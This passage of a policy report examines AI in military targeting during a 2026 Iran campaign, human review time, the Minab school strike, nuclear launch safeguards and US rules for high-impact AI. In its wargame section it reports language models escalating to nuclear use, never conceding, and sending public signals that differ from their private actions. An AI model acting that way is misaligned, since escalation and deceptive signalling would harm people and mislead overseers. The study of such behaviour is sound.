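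In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target, and an analyst can check the label. A user then selects the target and compares the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or other weapon that could hit it. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. People therefore decide whether the label is right, whether to strike and which weapon to use, but a demonstration can't show how carefully tired staff make those decisions during a war.

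The language model makes part of Maven conversational, unlike the software in the Air Force sprints. Users can ask it questions in ordinary language, have it look for patterns in thousands of detections, or upload documents for analysis. Maven can also summarise intelligence reports and draft courses of action, according to a Pentagon spokesperson in Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. The Pentagon declined to give examples from Iran. Air Force Times reports that the model also ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. If so, a reviewer who relied on the justification wasn't getting an independent check, because the same model had ranked the target.

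The model was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. The Pentagon has also credited Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* describes a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that links Grok to the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Stanley made the statement as part of an effort to block a lawsuit over pollution from xAI's data centres, which gave him a reason to stress Grok's importance. His account also seems to conflict with Kane and Chaudhry (2026), who write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that only one company's models were cleared for the Pentagon's most highly classified networks until 1 May. Grok may have run on less sensitive networks, but it is unclear what it did.

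In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over Anthropic's terms for Claude, which ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop those limits and allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which requires defence contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed results by the time CSIS wrote. On 1 May the Pentagon cleared seven more suppliers for its most classified networks.

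Neither of the disputed limits would clearly have stopped staff from using Claude to rank targets that a person then approved. The dispute matters here mainly because it forces a change of model, which requires new testing.

### Counting the targets

The main figures for the scale of the campaign, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, come from the US military. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, calling the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets". At the same hearing on 14 May, he said the period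 was 38 days, according to Rev's transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*. Kane and Chaudhry describe the 13,000 as strikes, which is a slightly different measure because one target can be struck several times.

That is an average of about 342 targets a day, or one every four minutes. The first day's rate was almost three times as high.

CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. This doesn't fit well with Cooper's comparison, which implies that American forces managed about half as much in 2003 without it. The reduction in staff is better documented. CSIS quotes an assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 war.

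Stanley also told Congress that the tools had cut targeting "from days into seconds". Later in the same statement he said synchronising targeting in Central Command's region had gone from weeks to hours. He didn't define either measure. If "seconds" is the time the software takes to prepare a target, it doesn't include the time a person takes to check it.

These figures don't include how many targets the software proposed, how many of those were wrong or how many staff rejected. The military may not be able to work this out. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) reports that when journalists asked about a strike that had killed a civilian, a spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes. Without a record of which strikes used AI, nobody can calculate an override rate or compare strikes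 planned with AI to those planned without it.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. AI didn't necessarily cause the rise in deaths, because the number and kind of strikes also change from one campaign to the next. But the lack of evidence undermines the Pentagon's claim that the technology makes decisions better as well as faster.

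The Pentagon has measured usage. Breaking Defense reports that classified use of Maven rose by 89% from one month to the next during the campaign, and that language-model use reached about 20 billion tokens in a day. That would be 400,000 tokens for each of the 50,000 users Stanley reported in May, more than even a heavy individual user gets through, so automated agents probably account for much of it. By September more than 100,000 people were using the system (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Heavy use shows that staff find a tool helpful or that their commanders expect them to use it, but it is no better than the acceptance rate as evidence that the advice is sound.

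### How long a reviewer has

A day has 86,400 seconds, so one person checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours, without a break, would have 86 seconds for each. The real number of reviewers was presumably larger. In general,

time per check = (reviewers on duty × 86,400 seconds) ÷ (targets × checks per target).

| Reviewers on duty all day | One check per target | Two separate checks per target |
|---|---|---|
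| 1 | 86 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 1.2 hours |

A reviewer can read a summary and click a button in 86 seconds, but two hours would allow them to compare old and new satellite images, look the place up and ask someone who knows the area. No known account gives the number of reviewers in the Iran campaign, so the 86-second figure doesn't prove that approval was a formality, and official assurances that people made the decisions don't rule that out.

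The time available to review each target depends on when the reviews happened and how staff were divided between stages, as well as how many were on duty. Staff may have reviewed many of the first day's targets weeks or months before the war, which would leave more time for the rest. However, early approvals go out of date, so someone has to check those targets again shortly before the strike. The slowest stage also matters more than the total number of staff. With 20 analysts but only two lawyers, each lawyer would have less than three minutes per target, however long the analysts took.

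An average also doesn't show how staff divide their time. Twenty reviewers on duty around the clock have 480 hours a day between them. If they spend 15 minutes on each of 950 simple targets, such as radar sites in open desert, they have almost five hours for each of the remaining 50. This would be a sensible way to work quickly if somebody can tell which 50 are near schools, hospitals and homes.

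Higher targeting rates would strain even this arrangement. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the book *Project Maven*, report that the programme has since accelerated to 5,000 targets in a single day. At that rate, the same 20 reviewers would have under six minutes for each target.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities put the death toll at 175 or more, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026). Other reports give lower totals.

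The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike on the school. Central Command was attacking a neighbouring base that had once included the school building. Central Command officers had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The data were at least about ten years old. According to the legal analysis site Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off from the base, its watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. By February 2026 its civilian use was visible in publicly available satellite images, and the school had had an online presence for years. Central Command reportedly didn't check the old record against current images.

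Later reports suggest that people had several chances to catch the mistake. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school, that the intelligence agency's target database had flaws, and that the move to its replacement was delayed. In a report carried by KEYT, an official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers.

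Independent investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the release of the findings in July. The Pentagon's review was still unpublished in September.

Accounts differ on whether AI contributed to the school strike. In March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed people, not AI, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a September Bloomberg investigation, though its headline goes well beyond what Bloomberg reported. According to that summary, officials involved in the unpublished review saw overreliance on AI as one contributing cause,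 along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts.

The two accounts can both be true, because trusting software too much is a human mistake. The September account deserves more weight, since its sources worked on the review and had six more months of evidence. But it is still a report of what unnamed officials said about a document the public can't read, and "overreliance on AI" could mean several different things:

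| What staff may have relied on | Evidence that would confirm it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Software that proposed the school as a target or ranked it highly | Logs with the school on a list the software produced | Test the software on old and mislabelled sites |
| A map that displayed the old record without its age | A copy of the screen staff saw | Display the date of the last check, and block old records until someone renews them |
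| An assumption that the software had already looked for civilians | Interviews and written procedures | Name the person who must check, and require current images |

No public evidence shows which of these happened, if any did. The strike's timing, on the day Maven helped to hit 1,000 targets, is not evidence for any of them. The established cause was an old record that nobody corrected, and that error could have led to the same children's deaths without any AI.

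The case exposes a weakness in giving sensitive targets more review time. The database labelled the school as part of a military base, so a system that sorted targets by those labels would have assigned it a quick review. A second reviewer working from the same record would probably have approved it too. Reviewers need to check the record against a separate source, such as a recent image or a public map.

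### What Congress heard about human approval

On 16 September 2026, the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon or Palantir. Their testimony is therefore informed opinion about a risk and doesn't show how staff approved targets in Iran.

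The general point is hard to dispute. Approval gives someone control only if they have time to look, information that doesn't come from the tool, and a realistic chance of saying no. In the automation bias experiments described earlier, skilled people accepted wrong advice even when they had the evidence in front of them and were not in combat.

At the hearing in May, Representative Sara Jacobs pointed out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, covers individual weapon systems, while staff use Maven earlier, when they are identifying possible targets. She asked which policy ensures human responsibility at that stage. Stanley replied for the Pentagon that long-standing rules on lethal force apply and that commanders remain responsible.

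Those rules may well settle who is responsible, but Stanley named none that sets a minimum review time or specifies what staff must check when software proposes the target. He first said that civilian harm was not the responsibility of the Pentagon's research and engineering arm, which includes his office. When Jacobs asked whether his team looked at that risk when choosing tools, Stanley said it did so "every day", but he described no test for it.

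### The policy behind rapid release

The push for speed dates from 9 January 2026, when Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon. He wrote that "Speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Imperfect alignment means that a model may do something its users don't intend.

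Hegseth told Stanley's office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be available within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. The order requires the office to make rapid deployment possible, but does not require every new model to be used for every task. The public text does not set a longer period for choosing targets than for drafting emails.

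He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute, including the Pentagon's own tests. The memo lists testing and certification as "blockers", along with contracting and hiring. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development*, Hegseth said that barriers such as testing "are now treated as operational risks".

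The memo requires Stanley's office to report how quickly projects deploy, and it bases future funding mainly on how much people use a system and its effect on the mission. The public text sets no maximum error rate and no condition for withdrawing a tool that proves unsafe. A manager who follows these incentives will release early and encourage heavy use, so the organisation can end up with many users without knowing how often they accept bad advice.

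President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced a Biden administration memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from governance first to adoption first. NSPM-11 orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced models available "without delay". It also requires systems to be reliable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing.

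Kane and Chaudhry criticise NSPM-11 for demanding assurance without naming an office to provide it or directing money to it, while ordering the deployment of new models within a month. The 30-day target is in Hegseth's memo, not NSPM-11. The presidential memorandum also gives the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods, and calls for plans for an AI test range if funds are available. Kane and Chaudhry's central criticism still holds because NSPM-11 doesn't make deployment wait for the methods or give any named office the power to hold back a model that fails.

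One clause in NSPM-11 could help with drift. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change a system American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should prevent a supplier from quietly replacing the model mid-campaign. The clause also bars a company from disabling a system or preventing its use, which would also rule out control that a supplier might want in a dispute like Anthropic's.

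Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon office that has overseen responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

### The argument over speed

The best reason to deploy these tools quickly is that an enemy adapts. Owen West, who directs the Pentagon's unit for buying commercial technology, told the May hearing that in drone warfare, rounds of improvement determine who is winning "month to month and sometimes week to week". A tool that takes two years to certify may be outdated by the time it is approved.

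Live use also reveals faults that tests miss. The first Maven engineers built software to recognise objects in video, then discovered that good recognition did little for analysts who had to work across eight disconnected screens. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), Stanley acknowledged that the Iran war had exposed another gap, the lack of a way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the weapons in stock. The clinics in Kenya and the call-takers in Nashville also discovered faults through live use.

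Slow planning can also kill people, because a mobile missile launcher may fire and leave while a targeting cell spends six hours approving a strike on it. Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer quoted by CSIS that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Software that gathers the data could give them far more time for judgment. Software might also have saved the school, since some targeting experts cited by The Decoder think an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious sites for a person to review.

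These are good arguments, but each has limits. The first applies much more strongly to drones and jamming than to target records, since an enemy's rapid adaptation is no reason to skip checking whether a building is a school. Learning from use requires someone to notice and record faults. When a missile hits its assigned coordinates, the screen shows a success even if those coordinates were wrong, and a military that can't tell which strikes used AI will have trouble learning from them.

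The third argument depends on whether commanders use the time they save to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, one of the September witnesses, says that the military mainly uses these systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Defense One (2026) made a similar criticism in March, calling it a preference for tactics over strategy. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. That is weak evidence about the software, which can't set a war's aims, but it counts against treating the number of targets as a measure of success.

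Kane and Chaudhry argue for more preparation, though they think many of the old barriers deserved to be removed. They worry most about errors that no one has mapped. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those rates are probably out of date, and they may not apply to Maven, which can give its model documents to work from. The wide range matters more, because it means that good results on one task are a poor guide to results on another. They add that staff who don't know when a model fails may trust it too much or stop using it altogether. Since suppliers keep changing their models, testing once before release isn't enough.

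Thirty days could be long enough for a test. At an hour per case, 17 experts could judge about 3,000 independent cases in a month, enough to show a serious-error rate below one in 1,000 if they found no serious errors. But suppliers release new versions several times a year, and the experts would have to repeat the test on each version for every task in which a mistake could kill someone.

A silent trial could supply the cases even faster. At the average rate of the Iran campaign, a new model running alongside the old one, with its output hidden from planners, would process about 3,000 real targets in nine days. The trial would probably take longer than that, because many targets would resemble one another and experts would still have to establish the right answers. But a military at war has far more live cases than most hospitals, and it could run this stage without delaying strikes. Meanwhile,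 it could use new models immediately for low-stakes work such as summarising supply reports. A military that wants to deploy new models quickly therefore has good reason to have the staff and test cases ready before the next one comes out, rather than skip the silent trial.

### NATO's version

NATO took longer to declare its own version of Maven ready. *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) reports that NATO announced in August 2026 that the system had reached full operational capability after extensive testing across Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. About 550 people used the system in exercises at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre to follow events and make decisions.

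NATO's approach is closer to staged deployment, because it ran its tests before the declaration, when it was not at war and no one's life depended on the results. But American units had also used Maven in exercises for years before the Iran war, so the difference between the two is smaller than it looks. It is also impossible to know from NATO's exercises how its staff would have coped with 1,000 targets in a day.

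The announcement is also hard to interpret as a gate. "Full operational capability" is a military term for having the equipment, training and people to use a system as intended, and doesn't measure accuracy. The figure of 550 is the number of users, not test cases, and the magazine's account doesn't give an error rate, a pass mark or the number of planted mistakes that staff caught. If NATO recorded these, publishing even a summary would let its members compare them with the American experience.

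## Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions of people within an hour, and nobody could call the missiles back. Launch decisions are therefore the clearest case for excluding an AI tool, however well it performs in tests. The United States and China have both said that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their commitments still allow AI in much of the work leading up to it.

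### What governments have promised

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser called it the first such statement by the two countries, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point. The statement does not define "control" or provide for inspections, and it covers only two of the nine nuclear-armed states.

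Congress soon adopted its own version in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, one of the yearly laws that set defence policy. The section, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three safeguards: weapons must work as intended, crews must be able to confirm that an order is genuine, and there must be "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" about using nuclear weapons.

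The section has little legal force. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists its title as a "Sense of Congress", a form Congress uses to state a view without creating an enforceable duty. Read literally, the last safeguard also concerns how people carry out a President's decision, and does not limit what software may tell the President beforehand. This omission seems deliberate. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the section, describes the section as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications.

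The following year's act seems to have changed little. LawAI, a legal research group, identifies five of the act's AI provisions as especially important, and none concerns nuclear launch.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 act, which appeared in June 2026, is stronger. It would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft does not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill eight days earlier. By mid-October the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the act, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). The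 ban on AI launch decisions will take effect only if the final law includes it.

Presidents Trump and Xi reached a further understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. So far, only Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has publicly described its content, in remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the two agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

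The new commitment is broader than the 2024 statement because it includes conventional war, but it is also weaker, because an officer who presses a button when software recommends it is "involved" but has little control. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, and it is unclear whether the 2024 commitment still stands alongside the new one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. They could settle the details in the AI dialogue they agreed to in September, which was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

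### What a human decision leaves open

Deciding to launch is one step among several, and the nuclear commitments treat the steps very differently:

| Step | Limit on AI |
|---|---|
| Detecting a possible attack | None; Encode describes section 1638 as allowing AI here |
| Summarising intelligence for the President | No specific limit |
| Choosing nuclear targets | None in the Senate draft; Gillibrand's bill would ban AI |
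| Drafting and ranking the options | No specific limit |
| Deciding whether to launch | Human control under the 2024 statement; the Senate draft would ban AI |
| Carrying out the order | Human action, under section 1638 |

Suppose software classifies a radar track as a missile, a language model summarises the evidence as "high confidence", and another model ranks four possible responses. Waiting for confirmation comes fourth, so an aide with a one-page limit leaves it out. The President then picks one of the other three, all of which are strikes. This satisfies the 2024 statement because a human made the decision, but software largely determined the President's beliefs and options.

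Early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, as Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said that AI was now "integral" to its mission because it helps to analyse large streams of data. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quoted the remark in a July speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). It is unclear from the remark which tasks the AI performs or whether any of them would feed into a launch decision. Kimball worries that faster processing will weaken human oversight of both nuclear plans and the final order.

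Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could amplify a leader's blind spots, speed up escalation and bury the leader in information. A rule about who gives the order addresses none of these risks. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Such safeguards might require every briefing to mark which statements came from a model, every list of options to include waiting, and at least one adviser to work from the sensor data without seeing the model's summary.

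### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave in invented nuclear crises. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models were significantly more aggressive and that small changes in the framing of the scenario affected them strongly. Payne adds that such experiments typically used single decisions or very simple games, which leave no room for reputation or learning.

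Payne's own experiment was longer and more elaborate. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on those of the Cold War. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Seven scenarios covered crises such as a test of an alliance, a race for resources and a threat to a regime's survival. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline.

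On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words without a numerical ranking. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told the change was accidental.

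| Highest level reached, as a share of games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts and other signals, or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical (battlefield) nuclear use, or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes, or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

These percentages are consistent with 14 appearances per model, counting both sides when a model played itself. On that basis, models crossed the threshold for tactical use in 32 of 42 appearances, or 76%. The true rate of use may be lower, because the count includes every higher rung, some of which are only threats. Payne also reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, but this figure measures alerts and threats rather than use.

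All-out nuclear war happened three times in the games. Gemini chose it once. The accident rule caused the other two cases, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose one in any game, even when it was losing badly. Nuclear threats also rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

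The most useful result for test designers is the effect of deadlines. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Testers who ran only open-ended games would have thought it cautious. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have caused part of the difference. The result is still relevant to real launch decisions, which are made under extremely tight deadlines.

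### What the games can and cannot show

The games are weaker evidence of how models would advise real leaders. The models played heads of state, and some of their instructions encouraged boldness. One side's leader had a risk-tolerant style, and in one type of scenario the models were told that the opportunity might not come again. A model that fires nuclear weapons in such a role might give a real official quite different advice. The tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people under the same rules would have done better. Later versions of the models may also behave differently.

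We also don't know how leaders would respond to the advice. A President might dismiss a reckless recommendation at once, or might be swayed by it, as skilled people were in the automation bias experiments. Planting dangerous advice in a crisis exercise for experienced officials would give some idea, but they would know that no lives were at stake.

A bad result in a game is much more informative than a good one. If a model turns to nuclear weapons as a deadline approaches, that is reason enough to keep it from being used by anyone facing a real deadline. A good result doesn't show that the model is safe. Claude never started an all-out nuclear war in 14 appearances, but even if those appearances were independent, the true rate could be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence.

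### The argument for exclusion

Staged deployment depends on learning from small mistakes. A hospital can withdraw a faulty chatbot after its first serious error, but a stop rule is useless if the first error starts a nuclear war. Launch decisions also have no equivalent of a supervised pilot, and the expected-loss test can't be applied because nobody could measure an error rate low enough to pass it.

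The difficulty shows up even in the comparatively simple task of deciding whether an alarm is real. The chance that it is real is

*pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* is the chance that the system detects an attack, and *f* is the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. Suppose that *p* is 1 in 10,000 during a tense period, *d* is 99% and *f* is 1 in 1,000. An alarm is then real only about 9% of the time, although the system sounds excellent.

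For 99% of alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall to about one in a million. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that would take 3 million days without a false alarm, or more than 8,000 years. Simulated data could supply more cases, but only with the kinds of false alarm that the designers had thought of. A silent trial could count false alarms but not missed attacks, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack.

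Human review can't make up for the missing evidence, because the reviewer would have so little time. A missile from another continent arrives in roughly half an hour, and detecting it, briefing the President and passing on an order all take part of that. The reviewer would also see the same sensor data as the software. In the strike on the school in Minab, an outdated record misled the people who prepared the target, even though they had far longer to check it.

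### The best reply

People make mistakes too, and banning AI would not improve the judgment of a frightened, exhausted leader. If software could expose a false alarm that people would have believed, excluding it could cause the war the ban is meant to prevent. Agahi notes that AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command offers opportunities as well as risks.

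In the best-known false alarm, in September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported several American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm. Better software might have recognised the reflection, but the alarm went no further because Petrov drew on knowledge outside the system (he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles) and was willing to disbelieve the screen.

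So the reply is a good argument for better analysis of warnings, but not for letting a model recommend a launch. The benefit comes from finding out whether missiles are really on their way, and a leader can get that without software recommending a response. A recommendation would add all the risks of overreliance to a judgment that nobody has been able to test.

AI could also do much of its useful work when no alarm is sounding. It could look for failing sensors, search years of old data for patterns that resemble launches, or design difficult false-alarm scenarios for crews to practise on. These uses can go through the ordinary deployment gates because experts would have weeks to check the results and a mistake would not start a war by itself.

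In live warning analysis, the hard case, one cautious design would let the software flag reasons to doubt an alarm but never add to anyone's confidence in it. If the software wrongly cast doubt on a real attack, a country whose submarines would survive could still respond later, whereas a launch in response to a false alarm can't be undone. The design is less attractive to a country whose weapons might all be destroyed on the ground. It could also backfire if crews took the absence of a flag as confirmation, so they would need to practise with false alarms that the software fails to flag.

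Another objection to exclusion comes from deterrence. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, examine how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Payne describes earlier experiments by the same researchers which suggest that automated threats can be more credible because they reduce human control. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may find that attractive. But the threat is credible only because nobody can stop it, even after a false alarm.

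That temptation is a reason to want rivals to accept the same exclusion. Verifying it would be difficult, because inspectors can count missiles far more easily than they can tell what software contributed to a briefing. Each country can still review its own systems, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed state to do so because AI is entering these systems before safeguards are in place. A review could trace each item in a launch briefing to its source and remove any model whose output reaches the President during an alert without an independent check.

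## Government rules that sort uses by stakes

Governments negotiate separately over the use of AI in nuclear launch. For other uses, they have begun to write general rules that set stricter requirements where AI could do more harm. In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 sets safeguards for federal agencies' riskier uses of AI. The European Union's AI Act binds companies as well as public bodies. Under both, the same language model can be subject to strict rules for one use and almost none for another.

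### What counts as high-impact

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the President, issued M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), to give the memo its full title, replaced a Biden administration memo on the same subject. Under its definition, a use of AI is "high-impact" if the agency treats what the tool produces as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects any of the following:

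- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, jobs and similar programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

A use therefore qualifies only if the decision matters enough and the AI plays a large enough part in it. The first condition covers the severity of a mistake, but the definition leaves out how many people one mistake can affect, whether anyone can undo it, and how long staff have to catch it.

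The memo also lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact. The table groups them by subject.

| Area | Uses presumed high-impact |
|---|---|
| Safety | Safety-critical functions of infrastructure, emergency services, fire systems, food safety and traffic control; robots and vehicles that could injure people; hazardous chemicals and biological agents; design and testing of equipment or public works that would be dangerous if they failed |
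| Force | Attack or active defence that could seriously injure people |
| Health | Medical functions of devices; diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment; allocation of care under public insurance; insurance costs and underwriting |
| Policing and borders | Risk scores for individuals, identification of suspects, crime forecasts, sentencing and parole; immigration, asylum and detention; biometric identification in public places |
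| Benefits and jobs | Eligibility for federal services, loans and housing; fraud detection; federal hiring, pay and dismissal |
| Other | Access to government buildings; sanctions and export controls; limits on protected speech; translation that is legally binding or directly informs a decision |

An agency can overcome the presumption by explaining in writing to its chief AI officer why a use does not meet the definition.

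### The minimum practices

Agencies must apply seven practices to every high-impact use:

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for expected real-world results, by querying the tool if the supplier withholds the model |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, likely harms and costs; get a review from someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool; have an official sign to accept the risk |
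| Monitoring | Keep testing, with periodic human review where feasible, to detect changes in the tool, its data or its setting |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret and act on the output of that particular tool |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight suited to the use and, when practicable, a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

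The list is sensible and covers drift, since agencies must reassess a tool after any significant modification. But the memo sets no minimum number of test cases and no error rate that would block a release. An agency could therefore test a medical triage tool on ten past patients, find no mistakes and report that it had tested the tool.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should let people opt out when possible and should still apply the practices "where practicable". Agencies need pilots to learn, but pilots can hurt people. The memo doesn't define "limited", whereas even Utah's regulatory sandbox set a 12-month term and a number of patients for each phase.

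For a use beyond the pilot stage, the chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must make this decision personally, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it. Some agencies are stricter. The National Archives, for example, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

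If a high-impact use doesn't follow a required practice and has no waiver, the agency must "safely discontinue" the use. Agencies must also have a plan for suspending any high-impact tool that performs badly, and must stop using it altogether if they can't adequately reduce the risk. However, each agency decides for itself what counts as bad performance.

### The April 2026 deadline

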